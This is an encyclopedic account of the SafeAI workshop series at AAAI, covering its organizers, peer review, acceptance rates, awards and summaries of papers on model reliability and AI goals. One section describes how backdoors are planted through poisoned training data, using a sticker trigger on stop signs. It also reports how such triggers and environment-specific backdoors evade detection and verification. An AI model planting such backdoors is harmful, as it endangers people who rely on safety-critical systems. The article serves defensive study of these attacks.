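# SafeAI: The AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety

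## The five editions: organizers, review and format

SafeAI, the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety, was a series of five research meetings on how to make AI systems safe. It took place once a year from 2019 to 2023, alongside the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the main conferences in the field. Its speakers and reviewers came from carmakers, aerospace companies, public research institutes, university machine learning groups and organizations concerned with long-term risks from AI.

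A workshop at a large AI conference is a small meeting on its own subject. The main conference reviews all its papers centrally, but each workshop's organizers write their own call for papers, recruit their own reviewers and fill a day or two with talks, often on work still in progress. SafeAI was always one of many workshops at AAAI. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* (Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues, 2019) lists 16, and *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program* (Bang, Barash and colleagues, 2020) lists 23. The number reached 39 in 2022, according to AAAI's summary of that year's workshops by Aha, Alderucci and colleagues, and was 32 in 2023. Several of the 2022 workshops drew between 50 and 80 people. SafeAI's organizers gave no attendance figure in their yearly reports.

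### Founding and aims

The first SafeAI took place in Honolulu on January 27, 2019, during AAAI-19. *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) lists the five founders on its title page. They came from different fields. Huáscar Espinoza worked on the engineering of safety-critical systems at CEA LIST, a digital technology institute of the French atomic energy commission. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh studied catastrophic risks at the University of Cambridge. Xiaowei Huang, at the University of Liverpool, worked on neural network verification, which means proving that a network stays within set limits. José Hernández-Orallo, at the Universitat Politècnica de València, worked on measuring what AI systems can do. Mauricio Castillo-Effen worked on autonomous systems at Lockheed Martin, the American aerospace and defence company.

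In their first call for papers, SafeAI's organizers started from the premise that safety should be a design principle, not an option. They wanted engineers to settle safety questions while designing a system instead of adding protections to a finished product. They also noted that levels of safety, ethical standards and degrees of legal liability vary, so designers have to make trade-offs. For example, a delivery robot that stops whenever its camera image is unclear will avoid hurting people but make few deliveries. The organizers argued that such choices make sense only when engineers consider technical and ethical questions together as part of the engineering problem.

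Eight questions followed, and they stayed almost the same through all five editions:

- What do existing methods for safe AI and machine learning achieve, and where are the gaps?
- How can engineers build trustworthy software architectures for AI?
- How can developers bring AI systems closer to ethical standards?
- What does safe interaction between people and machines require from safety engineering?
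- What has industry learned that bears on AI safety?
- How can evaluators describe AI systems by their risks and vulnerabilities?
- How can researchers develop sound technical visions and new paradigms for AI safety?
- How do capability and generality, and the trade-offs with performance, affect safety?

A list of 18 topics followed the questions. Some, such as runtime monitoring and safety standards, would be familiar to anyone who certifies aircraft software. Others came from research on advanced AI, such as reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend, and corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown from human operators. The organizers wanted to bring the two kinds of work together and promoted the call accordingly. In October 2018, Gleirscher forwarded it to a mailing list for system safety engineers (Gleirscher 2018, *CfP*).

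In the call for the fourth edition, SafeAI changed its stated goal from "truly safe" systems to "demonstrably safe" ones. A safety engineer would notice the difference, since certification depends on evidence that other people can check. SafeAI returned to "truly safe" in the 2023 preface.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had a more practical reason to take part. Its news item *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), published four days after the Honolulu meeting, presented such workshops as a way to embed safety in the wider field and to give good safety research a venue. Few peer-reviewed outlets took papers on corrigibility in 2019, so having a venue was probably as important to the author of such a paper as the debate.

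### Organizers and program committee

The group of organizers grew to eight for the second edition. The three newcomers were Xin Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong; Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology; and John McDermid of the University of York, a specialist in safety-critical software. The same eight ran the 2021 edition.

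Gabriel Pedroza of CEA LIST joined in 2022 and was listed first among the nine editors in Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022), *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)*. Espinoza, who had been listed first until then, had moved from CEA LIST to ECSEL JU, a European public-private partnership for electronics research, and was now listed fifth. A researcher from CEA LIST, a French institute, was therefore listed first in all five editions.

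The organization changed more in 2023, when SafeAI's *Committees* page listed an organizing committee of four (Pedroza, Huang, Chen and Andreas Theodorou of Umeå University) and a separate steering committee of four (Hernández-Orallo, Castillo-Effen, Mallah and McDermid). Espinoza moved to the program committee, whose members review submissions and recommend which to accept. Ó hÉigeartaigh is not listed on any of the three committees. Huang, Hernández-Orallo and Castillo-Effen were the only founders to serve as organizers or steering members in every edition.

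The program committee shows best whose judgement shaped SafeAI. In 2023 it had 53 members. Sorting them by employer, and then sorting everyone outside industry by field, gives the following picture:

- **Industry, 18 members.** Six worked for companies in the car business (Argo AI, Audi, BMW, DENSO, Renault and Valeo), three for the aerospace firms Airbus and Thales, seven for the computing companies Huawei, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA, and two for smaller firms.
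- **Safety and systems engineering, 19 members.** Most came from public institutes such as CEA LIST, the German Fraunhofer institutes, NASA Ames and the German Aerospace Center, or from the University of York.
- **Machine learning and other AI research, 12 members.** Nearly all held university posts.
- **Long-term risk, 4 members.** These were Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, Brian Tse, an affiliate at Oxford, and John Burden of Cambridge.

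Some members could be placed in more than one category. Burden would also fit under machine learning, and Francesca Rossi, listed under industry for her post at IBM, also had a post at the University of Padova. But no reasonable re-sorting would change the proportions much. About seven in ten members were engineers in public research or employees of companies, and less than a tenth were researchers known mainly for work on long-term risk.

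That wing was somewhat stronger on the 2021 committee. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) lists 55 committee members, including the eight organizers. The list includes Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley institute that works on aligning AI with human interests. Neither was on the 2023 committee, although Nitzberg was a panellist in Washington that year. The 2023 committee had nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, the companies that were then building the most capable general models.

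### Submissions and acceptance

Authors could submit a full technical paper of six to eight pages, a shorter position paper, or a one-page proposal for a talk. Review was single-blind, meaning that reviewers were anonymous but could see authors' names. Authors could choose to hide their names too. The organizers promised two or three reviewers per paper in the calls for papers, and reported at least two.

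SafeAI submissions were peer reviewed, but quickly. For the 2022 edition, full papers were due on November 19, 2021, and the organizers scheduled decisions for 17 days later, on December 6. With 53 submissions and two reviews each, the committee had to write at least 106 reviews in that time. By comparison, every paper at a 2023 AAAI workshop on graphs and learning received at least three reviews, and many received five, according to its organizers.

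Single-blind review is also awkward in a small field where organizers submit papers themselves. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored a paper in 2019 and a poster in 2021, and Pedroza, Espinoza and Huang all had papers or posters in 2022. This is common at workshops, but the calls for 2019, 2020 and 2022 set out no rule for such cases.

The table gives the results for each edition. The counts come from Barash and colleagues for 2019, Bang and colleagues for 2020, Espinoza and colleagues for 2021, and Aha and colleagues for 2022. The 2023 counts come from *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

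| Edition | Submissions | Accepted | Full-paper rate | Overall rate | Session titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu, January 27, 2019 | 33 | 12 full papers, 10 posters | 36% | 67% | Safe Planning and Operation of Autonomous Systems; New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety; Safety in Automated Driving; Safety-Related AI Requirements and Characteristics; Adversarial Machine Learning |
| New York, February 7, 2020 | 45 | 13 full papers, 2 talks, 15 posters | 29% | 67% | Adversarial Machine Learning; Assurance Cases for AI-based Systems; Considerations for the AI Safety Landscape; Fairness and Bias; Uncertainty and Safe AI |
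| Online, February 8, 2021 | 44 | 13 full papers, 1 talk, 11 posters | 29.5% | 56.8% | Dynamic Safety and Anomaly Assessment; Safety Considerations for the Assurance of AI-based Systems; Adversarial Machine Learning and Trustworthiness; Safe Autonomous Agents |
| Online, February 28 to March 1, 2022 | 53 | 18 full papers, 3 talks, 12 posters | 34.0% | 62.3% | Bias, Fairness and Value Alignment; Interpretability and Accountability; Robustness and Uncertainty; Safe Reinforcement Learning; AI Testing and Assessment |
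| Washington, February 13–14, 2023 | 48 | 17 full papers, 11 posters | 35% | 58% | AI/ML Learning, Explainability, Accuracy and Policy Alignment; Safety Assessment of AI-enabled systems; AI/ML for Safety Critical Applications: Assurance Cases and Datasets; ML/DL Robustness: GAM and Attack Detection; AI Safety Assessment: Failure-Cause Analysis, Assurance, Verification; AI Robustness: Adversarial and Attacks Learning; AI Robustness: Deep Reinforcement Learning; OoD Detection and Uncertainty for ML/DL Safety; Methods and Techniques for AI/ML Safety Assessment |

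In the 2023 titles, ML stands for machine learning, DL for deep learning, and OoD for "out-of-distribution", which describes inputs unlike the model's training data. "GAM" is probably a misprint for GAN, a type of image-generating network covered in one of the session's papers.

The percentages for 2019 are calculated from the counts. Barash and colleagues gave an overall rate of 39 percent, but 12 of 33 is 36 percent. They may have counted a thirteenth paper, by the invited speaker Peter Eckersley, since 13 of 33 is 39 percent. CSER reported that 22 papers were on the programme. According to dblp's bibliography, *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*, these were the 12 session papers, Eckersley's paper and nine posters.

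In 2023, the committee received 48 submissions and accepted 17 as full papers, a rate of 35 percent. It accepted another 11 as posters, for an overall acceptance rate of 58 percent.

The full-paper rate measures how hard it was to get a long slot, which depended on the timetable as well as on quality. Five full-length sessions with three or four papers each had room for about 17. The rate is a share of all submissions, whatever their type, not just of full-length manuscripts. The overall rate measures how likely a submission was to get onto the programme in some form. Neither rate measures the quality of the submissions, since a workshop could accept 35 percent of 48 papers whether they were strong or weak.

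Comparisons with other AAAI workshops are therefore rough. AI for Transportation accepted 23 of 71 submissions in 2022 (32 percent), and AI for Education accepted 15 of 28 in 2023 (54 percent). SafeAI's full-paper rate was about the same as the transport workshop's rate, and its overall rate was slightly higher than the education workshop's. The differences between SafeAI's editions don't mean much either, because the rise in the full-paper rate from 29 percent in 2020 to 35 percent in 2023 amounts to about three papers. Across all five editions, the committee accepted 73 full papers out of 223 submissions, about a third.

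The session titles show the workshop's priorities more clearly than its broad call for papers does. Every edition had a session on attacks on trained models and robustness against them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) appears in a session title only in 2019. Automated driving also had its own session only that year, though papers on driving continued to appear in later editions.

### Talks and debate

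SafeAI gave an unusually large share of its time to debate. In each session, a chair introduced the speakers and kept time, presenters had ten minutes per paper, and discussants criticised the papers before the audience joined in. In the 2021 timetable, a session of three papers lasted an hour, which left up to half an hour for debate. Poster presenters had two minutes each to pitch their work, until the organizers replaced the pitches with five-minute talks in 2023.

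The organizers asked participants to be critical but constructive. In their opening slides, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) warned that with so many perspectives in the room, any paper could probably be criticised harshly for missing something that mattered to another discipline. They added that the AI safety community had to be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be of any use. *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) repeated the request for constructive criticism.

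It is hard to judge how well this worked because the proceedings contain the papers but not the debates. The timetables show that organizers filled six of the eight discussant places in 2021, so much of the formal criticism came from the people who had put the programme together. The 2022 edition spread the job more widely and used authors from other sessions, but SafeAI's *Program* for that year lists Huang as a discussant in a session that included a paper he had co-written. The 2022 edition also left less time for debate. One session of two papers lasted 25 minutes, which left five minutes for debate if both speakers used their ten.

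Moving online in 2021 and 2022 affected who could take part. The 2021 programme ran from 8:00 to 16:30 UTC, which was a normal working day in western Europe and the middle of the night in California. The organizers said in 2022 that they had fitted the timetable to the speakers' time zones, and the second day again began at midnight on the American west coast. This suggests most speakers were in or near Europe, even though the parent conference was American.

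### Best paper award

SafeAI gave a best paper award every year. The program committee picked the candidates by review score, at least from 2020 on. In 2020 and 2021 everyone at the workshop could then vote for the winner. By 2023, according to SafeAI's *Best Paper Award* notice, only the workshop chairs voted. The prize was a certificate. The winners were:

- **2019:** Bryant Chen and seven co-authors at IBM Research, for *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, on finding tampered training data. CSER's *safeai 2019* page names four other candidates, including a paper by Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two colleagues.
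- **2020:** two papers from a field of five candidates, as SafeAI announced. Maximilian Henne, Adrian Schwaiger, Karsten Roscher and Gereon Weiss won for *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*. Rick Salay and five co-authors won for *PURSS*, on uncertain perception in self-driving cars.
- **2021:** Saasha Nair, Sina Shafaei, Daniel Auge and Alois Knoll, for a test of "crash prediction networks" in a driving simulator. Three of the four had presented an earlier paper on the same idea in Honolulu.
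- **2022:** He, León and Belardinelli, for *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, on keeping a learning agent away from dangerous actions.
- **2023:** Matthias König, Annelot Bosman, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn, for *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, a comparison of tools that check neural networks.

Five of these six papers concern the reliability of trained models or of the cars that use them. Only the 2022 winner is about how an agent should behave while it pursues a goal. The award did not shift away from engineering when the voters changed, so participants and chairs evidently had similar tastes.

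### Publication

SafeAI published its papers through CEUR-WS, a free online series for workshop proceedings. According to SafeAI's *Submissions* page, authors kept the copyright under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the text with credit. Publication was "archival", meaning that nobody could withdraw a paper once it was online. Authors could also keep an accepted paper out of the volume, which matters to those who hope to publish the same work later at a conference or in a journal that refuses previously published papers.

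Some authors took that option or dropped out for other reasons, so the proceedings are not a full record of the programme. The 2022 timetable has 16 papers in its five technical sessions, but dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* lists only 14 of them in the proceedings. Two of the 12 posters are also missing, including *Near-Term AI as an Existential Risk Factor*, by Ben Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen. Judging by its title, it was one of the few contributions that year to deal directly with risks to humanity as a whole.

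## Papers and talks on making trained models dependable

Much of SafeAI's programme dealt with a problem in certifying products that contain neural networks. For conventional aircraft software, engineers write requirements and trace each piece of code back to one. They can't do this with a trained model. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) explains that a model often has millions of parameters, that different subsets of them are active for different inputs, and that they come from example data rather than physics or written requirements. To trace a parameter to a requirement, engineers would first have to trace the data.

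Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021) said in *EUROCAE WG114*, a SafeAI keynote on aviation standards, that companies often use machine learning for tasks that are hard to specify, such as pedestrian detection. Nobody can write a complete rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so engineers need other evidence that the detector is safe. They can check the training data for tampering, have the model report its uncertainty, prove that small changes to an input don't change the output, or combine test results into a safety argument. SafeAI published or hosted work on each of these approaches.

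### Detecting tampered training data

Companies often train models on data that other people collected, and an attacker who supplies some of that data can plant a backdoor. For example, the attacker can add a sticker to some pictures of stop signs and label them as speed limit signs. The trained network still recognizes ordinary stop signs, so it passes normal tests, but anyone can make it misread a real stop sign by putting the sticker on it.

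Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a way to find such samples without a trusted set of clean data. This IBM paper won SafeAI's first best paper award. Its starting point is that the network gives a real speed limit sign and a stickered stop sign the same label for different reasons. The difference should show up in the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce. The method works as follows:

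1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training sample through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Group the samples by the class the network assigns to them.
4. Compress each sample's activations to about ten numbers, because distances become less informative when there are thousands of dimensions.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres.
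6. Decide whether either cluster contains tampered samples.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when the data are clean. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. The most reliable was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the samples left out. If its predictions mostly match their labels, the samples are probably legitimate. If it mostly puts them in another class, they probably came from that class and were tampered with. The other two tests take less computation. One compares the sizes of the clusters, and the other uses a "silhouette score" that measures how cleanly the data fall into two groups.

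The team tested the method on handwritten digits, American traffic signs and film reviews. With 10 percent of the digit data poisoned, it separated tampered from clean samples with 99.97 percent accuracy, compared with 58.6 percent for clustering the raw images. Accuracy was 100 percent on the signs and the reviews. The team also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether natural variety within a class would reduce accuracy, which stayed at 99.9 percent or higher.

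They could also repair a poisoned network by correcting the labels of the tampered samples and training on those samples a little longer. This took 14 passes through the corrected samples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data. The repair cut the error rate from about a third to under 2 percent for every digit.

These were small datasets with conspicuous triggers, and the attacker could change the data but not the training process. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around the defence but called for more work on whether one existed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) later reported that the clusters do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) identified triggers in networks that nobody had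 attacked and tested the defence on those triggers. The silhouette scores of clean and triggered images overlapped, and some clean sets looked more suspicious than triggered ones.

The 2022 result is weaker evidence against Chen and colleagues' method than it looks, because they designed the method to find poisoned training data and that experiment had none. They had also warned that the silhouette score was imperfect, since two of their own ten poisoned classes scored no higher than some clean ones. The method is still a reasonable first check on data from outside suppliers, but a model that passes may still have a backdoor. By 2023, some SafeAI authors were looking for backdoors in a network's weights instead, including Hossain and Oates, whose paper is in the programme of Pedroza and colleagues.

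### Knowing when a model is unsure

A self-driving car can tolerate mistakes by its image classifier if the classifier reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The car can then slow down or switch to a simpler system that engineers have verified. Mistakes made with high confidence are dangerous because they don't trigger these safeguards.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, by Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, a joint winner of the 2020 award, compares methods for this case. It counts a prediction as certain if its confidence is above a chosen threshold. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs on which the model is certain but wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share of all inputs on which it is certain and right. Inputs on which the model is uncertain go to the fallback system.

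The following constructed example shows how the two rates move together. A classifier sees 1,000 images and gets 900 right.

| Threshold | Certain and right | Certain and wrong | Sent to fallback | Remaining accuracy | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Moderate | 780 | 30 | 190 | 78% | 3% |
| Strict | 600 | 10 | 390 | 60% | 1% |

The moderate threshold removes 70 errors but also loses 120 correct answers, fewer than two for each error removed. Going from moderate to strict removes only 20 more errors and loses another 180 correct answers, or nine for each error removed. Engineers have to read the two rates together, because a model that rejected every image would have a remaining error of zero but be useless.

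Henne and colleagues compared five methods for producing confidence scores. The baseline was softmax, the standard final step that turns a network's outputs into numbers resembling probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network many times with random parts switched off, while a deep ensemble averages several separately trained networks. The other two methods, learned confidence and evidential deep learning, train a single network to output an estimate of its own uncertainty.

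Deep ensembles did best on all three image collections: handwritten digits, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos of ten kinds of object. On CIFAR-10, the remaining error fell from almost 12 percent to 2 percent if the user accepted a remaining accuracy of 75 percent. That would send about 23 percent of the images to the fallback system, which is a lot for a car in traffic. On the digits, the ensemble cut the remaining error from 0.3 percent to under 0.1 percent with little loss of remaining accuracy, although the differences on that collection often involved only a handful of images.

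Learned confidence came second on CIFAR-10, but the comparison was not entirely even because the team ran it on a larger network than the other methods, where it worked better. Evidential deep learning performed so poorly on the traffic signs that the team left out those results. Softmax did surprisingly well on the signs, probably because the network was small, and its scores were much less useful with the larger network. The team left for later work the harder question of whether the methods can detect inputs unlike anything in the training data.

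*An Evaluation of “Crash Prediction Networks” (CPN) for Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, the 2021 best paper, addressed that question more directly. In it, Nair, Shafaei and colleagues tested an idea they had proposed in *Monitoring Safety of Autonomous Vehicles with Crash Prediction Network* (2019). A second network monitors the driving system and predicts whether its next action will cause a crash. If so, the car goes into a fail-safe mode, such as pulling over or handing control to the driver. For the 2021 tests, they used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained the network on 18,000 images that a driving agent collected in three simulated towns and tested it on 9,000 images from two other towns. A third of the images in each set showed situations that led to a crash.

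A version that used one camera frame at a time caught 57 percent of the crashes. Doubling the penalty for missed crashes during training raised this to 68 percent, and giving the network the last ten frames, so that it could detect motion, raised it to 74 percent. Of the ten-frame version's warnings, 87 percent were correct, but it took ten times as long to run. In simulated rain, which the training images did not include, the ten-frame version caught only 45 percent of the crashes.

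Overall accuracy was 88 percent in clear weather, which is less impressive given that a network that always answered "safe" would score 67 percent on the same images. The reported figures also imply about 330 false alarms on 6,000 safe images, or 5.5 percent. Nearly all ordinary driving is safe, so a car with that false-alarm rate would repeatedly enter fail-safe mode for no reason.

Nair and colleagues also applied Monte Carlo dropout to the single-frame version and found that its average uncertainty rose by about 30 percent in the rain. A monitor needs this kind of signal, but they did not report how many of the missed crashes it would have caught. More recent collision predictors work with recordings of real driving and still miss many collisions.

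### Proving robustness to small changes

Local robustness verification covers every input close to a given one, while testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. For an image x and a small number ε, the verifier either proves that the network gives the same answer for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε, or finds an x′ for which the answer changes.

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, the 2023 best paper by König, Bosman and colleagues, compares five tools for this task. All are "complete", meaning that they always reach a correct answer given enough time and memory. The team collected 79 networks from earlier research, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for CIFAR-10, and posed 100 problems for each. They set ε to 0.012, about three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Each tool had one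 processor core and an hour per problem.

No tool was best everywhere. The most common networks in the study use ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. These are the results for them:

| Tool | Digits: solved out of 2,500 | CIFAR-10: solved out of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | 358 | 307 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | 871 | 915 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 76 |
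| Verinet | 1,799 | 841 |
| At least one tool | 1,913 | 972 |

The tool nnenum was almost the best on digits but by far the worst on CIFAR-10. Running two tools side by side, for half an hour each, solved slightly more problems than running either one alone for an hour. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and Verinet together solved 963 problems, 48 more than Neurify alone.

The tools did worse on networks with other types of unit. They solved most of the digit problems for two of these types, but none of the 1,300 CIFAR-10 problems. Across the whole study, the tools together solved 4,027 of the 7,900 problems, or 51 percent. A tool can solve a problem by finding an image that fools the network, so a solved problem doesn't necessarily mean the network was robust. The study used small research networks and tiny pictures, far from what a car's cameras would need.

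The general finding has held up. König, Bosman and colleagues published an extended version of the study in a journal as *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), and in their slides on it, they report no single best tool among those that run on graphics processors either. The study also became a chapter of König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025). Engineers have also used verification on practical problems. For example, *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reports that the classifier was much more vulnerable to image noise than to changes in brightness or contrast.

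In June 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World* raised a more basic objection. Verifiers usually treat a network as exact mathematics, but the computer that runs it rounds its numbers. The paper proves that a verifier can be correct about the mathematical network and wrong about the deployed one. It also presents networks with backdoors that activate only in certain computing environments. Leading verifiers failed to give correct limits on how these networks behaved once deployed. This took deliberate sabotage, so it does not mean that ordinary proofs are usually wrong. But a certifier now has reason to ask whether a proof covers the hardware and software that will run the network.

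### Arguing that a component is safe enough

Test results and proofs alone aren't enough to show whether a product is acceptable, so safety engineers use an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim such as "this component is safe enough" to evidence. In *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases* (2022), a poster from the Fraunhofer institute for software engineering, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues addressed the part of the argument that relies on numbers. They gave the mathematics in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022).

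Their example is a component that recognizes stop signs on German roads. The engineers want to be 99.99 percent confident that it misses a sign without giving a warning in less than 0.2 percent of cases. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, 0.2 percent would be 200 such misses, but the component has to stay below 149 to allow for luck in the choice of images.

Other facts then change the allowance. The car might leave Germany or meet a redesigned sign, and Kläs and colleagues assume that this happens in 0.05 percent of cases and that the component always fails when it does. On the other hand, a runtime monitor can catch some misses. In the example it catches 85 of 200, from which the engineers can safely claim only 30 percent. A GPS check can also detect that the car has crossed the border. The combined formula is:

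P(unsafe) ≤ t × (1 − s − d) + s × (1 − g)

Here t is the upper limit on the miss rate from testing, s the chance of being outside the intended conditions, d the share of misses that the monitor catches, and g the share of out-of-scope cases that the GPS check catches. Solving for t gives the highest miss rate the component may have in testing:

| Included in the calculation | Correct test labels | 0.1% of test labels wrong |
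|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Plus use outside intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Plus runtime monitor | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Plus GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

If someone has labelled a picture of a stop sign "no stop sign", missing the sign counts as a correct answer. With one wrong label in a thousand, the number of misses allowed in the simplest case falls from 149 to 64. In this example, correcting the labels would help the safety argument more than adding the GPS check.

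The formula has a small flaw. The monitor can catch misses only when the car is within its intended conditions, so the first bracket should be (1 − s) × (1 − d). The published version understates the risk, but only by about three in ten million here. The inputs are a bigger weakness. All the figures are illustrative, s depends partly on expert judgement, and the authors had not yet tried the method on real systems.

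Kläs and colleagues also recommended general detectors for unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defence, but would not quantify them because nobody can assemble a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions. The same objection would apply to the rise in uncertainty that Nair and colleagues saw in the rain, which is useful as a warning but hard to turn into a probability. By 2025, other engineers were working on indicators that check an assurance case's claims while vehicles are on the road.

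### Certification, industry and system safety

SafeAI's industrial talks addressed who would set the rules for such evidence. The 2021 keynote presented a joint European and American group that was writing a standard for machine learning in aviation. The group included more than 500 engineers and scientists, some of them from the American and European aviation regulators. According to Gabreau and colleagues, its members listed the faults that could enter a model during development, studied the worst credible effect of each, and set objectives for preventing or detecting the faults.

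In 2022, Ganesh Pai, a safety specialist working at NASA Ames, gave a keynote on the same subject. According to SafeAI's *Speakers* (2022), he distinguished between development assurance, where confidence comes from a controlled development process, and assurance argumentation, where developers make an explicit case for the product. He was working on "dynamic assurance cases" that draw on both.

The standard has taken much longer than planned. The 2021 roadmap scheduled a first version for 2022, covering models that stop learning before they enter service, and a second for 2024, covering other kinds of AI. A notice for a 2026 keynote by Kirov, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, still described the standard as "currently being developed". *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on some machine learning applications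 in 2024 because existing standards do not fully cover AI.

French industry appeared most regularly at the workshop. In 2021, Juliette Mattioli of Thales and Rodolphe Gelin of Renault presented Confiance.ai, a national programme with a budget of €45 million whose partners included Airbus, Safran, Valeo and the energy company EDF. According to the abstract on SafeAI's *EUROCAE WG114* page, the partners wanted to build shared tools to help companies get from prototypes to certified products, and to develop them on real cases such as automatic braking for landing aircraft. The abstract gives no results. Confiance.ai had a 90-minute session at the workshop in 2022 and a panel in 2023. SafeAI's organizers had ties to Confiance.ai, since CEA, the parent body of CEA LIST, was one of its academic partners. Also in 2023, Martin Rothfelder of Siemens spoke about safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless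 regional trains.

Dobbe (2022) made the workshop's most fundamental criticism of this kind of work in *A System Safety Perspective for Developing and Governing Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers, and argues that high reliability in a component is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". For example, a perfect stop-sign detector won't help if a tree hides the sign, and a mediocre one may be safe in a car that slows down at every junction. Dobbe also quoted Leveson's finding that nearly all serious software accidents over two decades came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

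This is a fair objection to the papers on backdoors, uncertainty and robustness, which all measure a model's performance but not what happens around it. It applies less to Kläs and colleagues, who derive their target from an analysis of the whole vehicle. But they take that analysis as given, and if it overlooks a hazard, the calculation will not reveal it. Dobbe's approach has the opposite gap, because an engineer cannot use the seven lessons to decide whether a particular detector is good enough to install. A talk by Dietterich (2025) combined the two approaches. It began with how to fit machine learning into traditional safety engineering, then treated safety as a matter of control and continual redesign.

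## Papers and talks on what agents pursue

Leveson's point about flawed requirements has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward takes the place of written requirements. If a cleaning robot is rewarded only for clean floors, it may knock over a vase in its way. Every part of the robot would be working correctly, and better sensors would not help, because the designers left the vase out of the goal.

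Several SafeAI papers dealt with wrong or incomplete goals. This work used theorems and small simulations, and was much further from a finished product than the engineers' tests of sign detectors.

### Eckersley's case against a single objective

Peter Eckersley gave the invited talk at the first SafeAI. He worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, and at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. His subject was the objective function, which gives every outcome a score and so ranks all outcomes from worst to best. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have one. His examples included autonomous weapons, risk scores in criminal courts and software that allocates doctors' time. The argument runs as follows:

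1. These systems have to compare outcomes that differ in who lives, for how long and how well.
2. An objective function ranks any two outcomes, and does so consistently. If B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. Philosophers have proved that no such ranking can satisfy certain short lists of ethical conditions, although each condition is hard to reject.
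4. Every objective function for these decisions therefore violates at least one of the conditions.
5. People don't agree on which condition to give up, so it would be irresponsible for designers to build one answer into a machine.

The third premise needs an example. Eckersley took several proofs from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, and the simplest can be illustrated with invented welfare levels, where 100 is an excellent life and 1 is a life barely worth living.

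- The first population has 1,000 people at level 100.
- Raise them all to 101 and add a million people at level 1. Everyone who was there is better off and the new lives are worth living, so this is no worse.
- Put all 1,001,000 people at level 2. Welfare is now equal and higher on average, so this is at least as good.
- Raise everyone to level 3, which is better.

By these steps, a huge population at level 3 is better than 1,000 people with excellent lives. But most people also believe that some population with excellent lives, such as those 1,000 people, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, so the ranking is circular.

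Eckersley considered several ways to avoid the problem. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. A formula that weighs total against average welfare might look sensible for today's population, but in a much larger one the average would hardly count. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but he thought it premature for a machine to do so.

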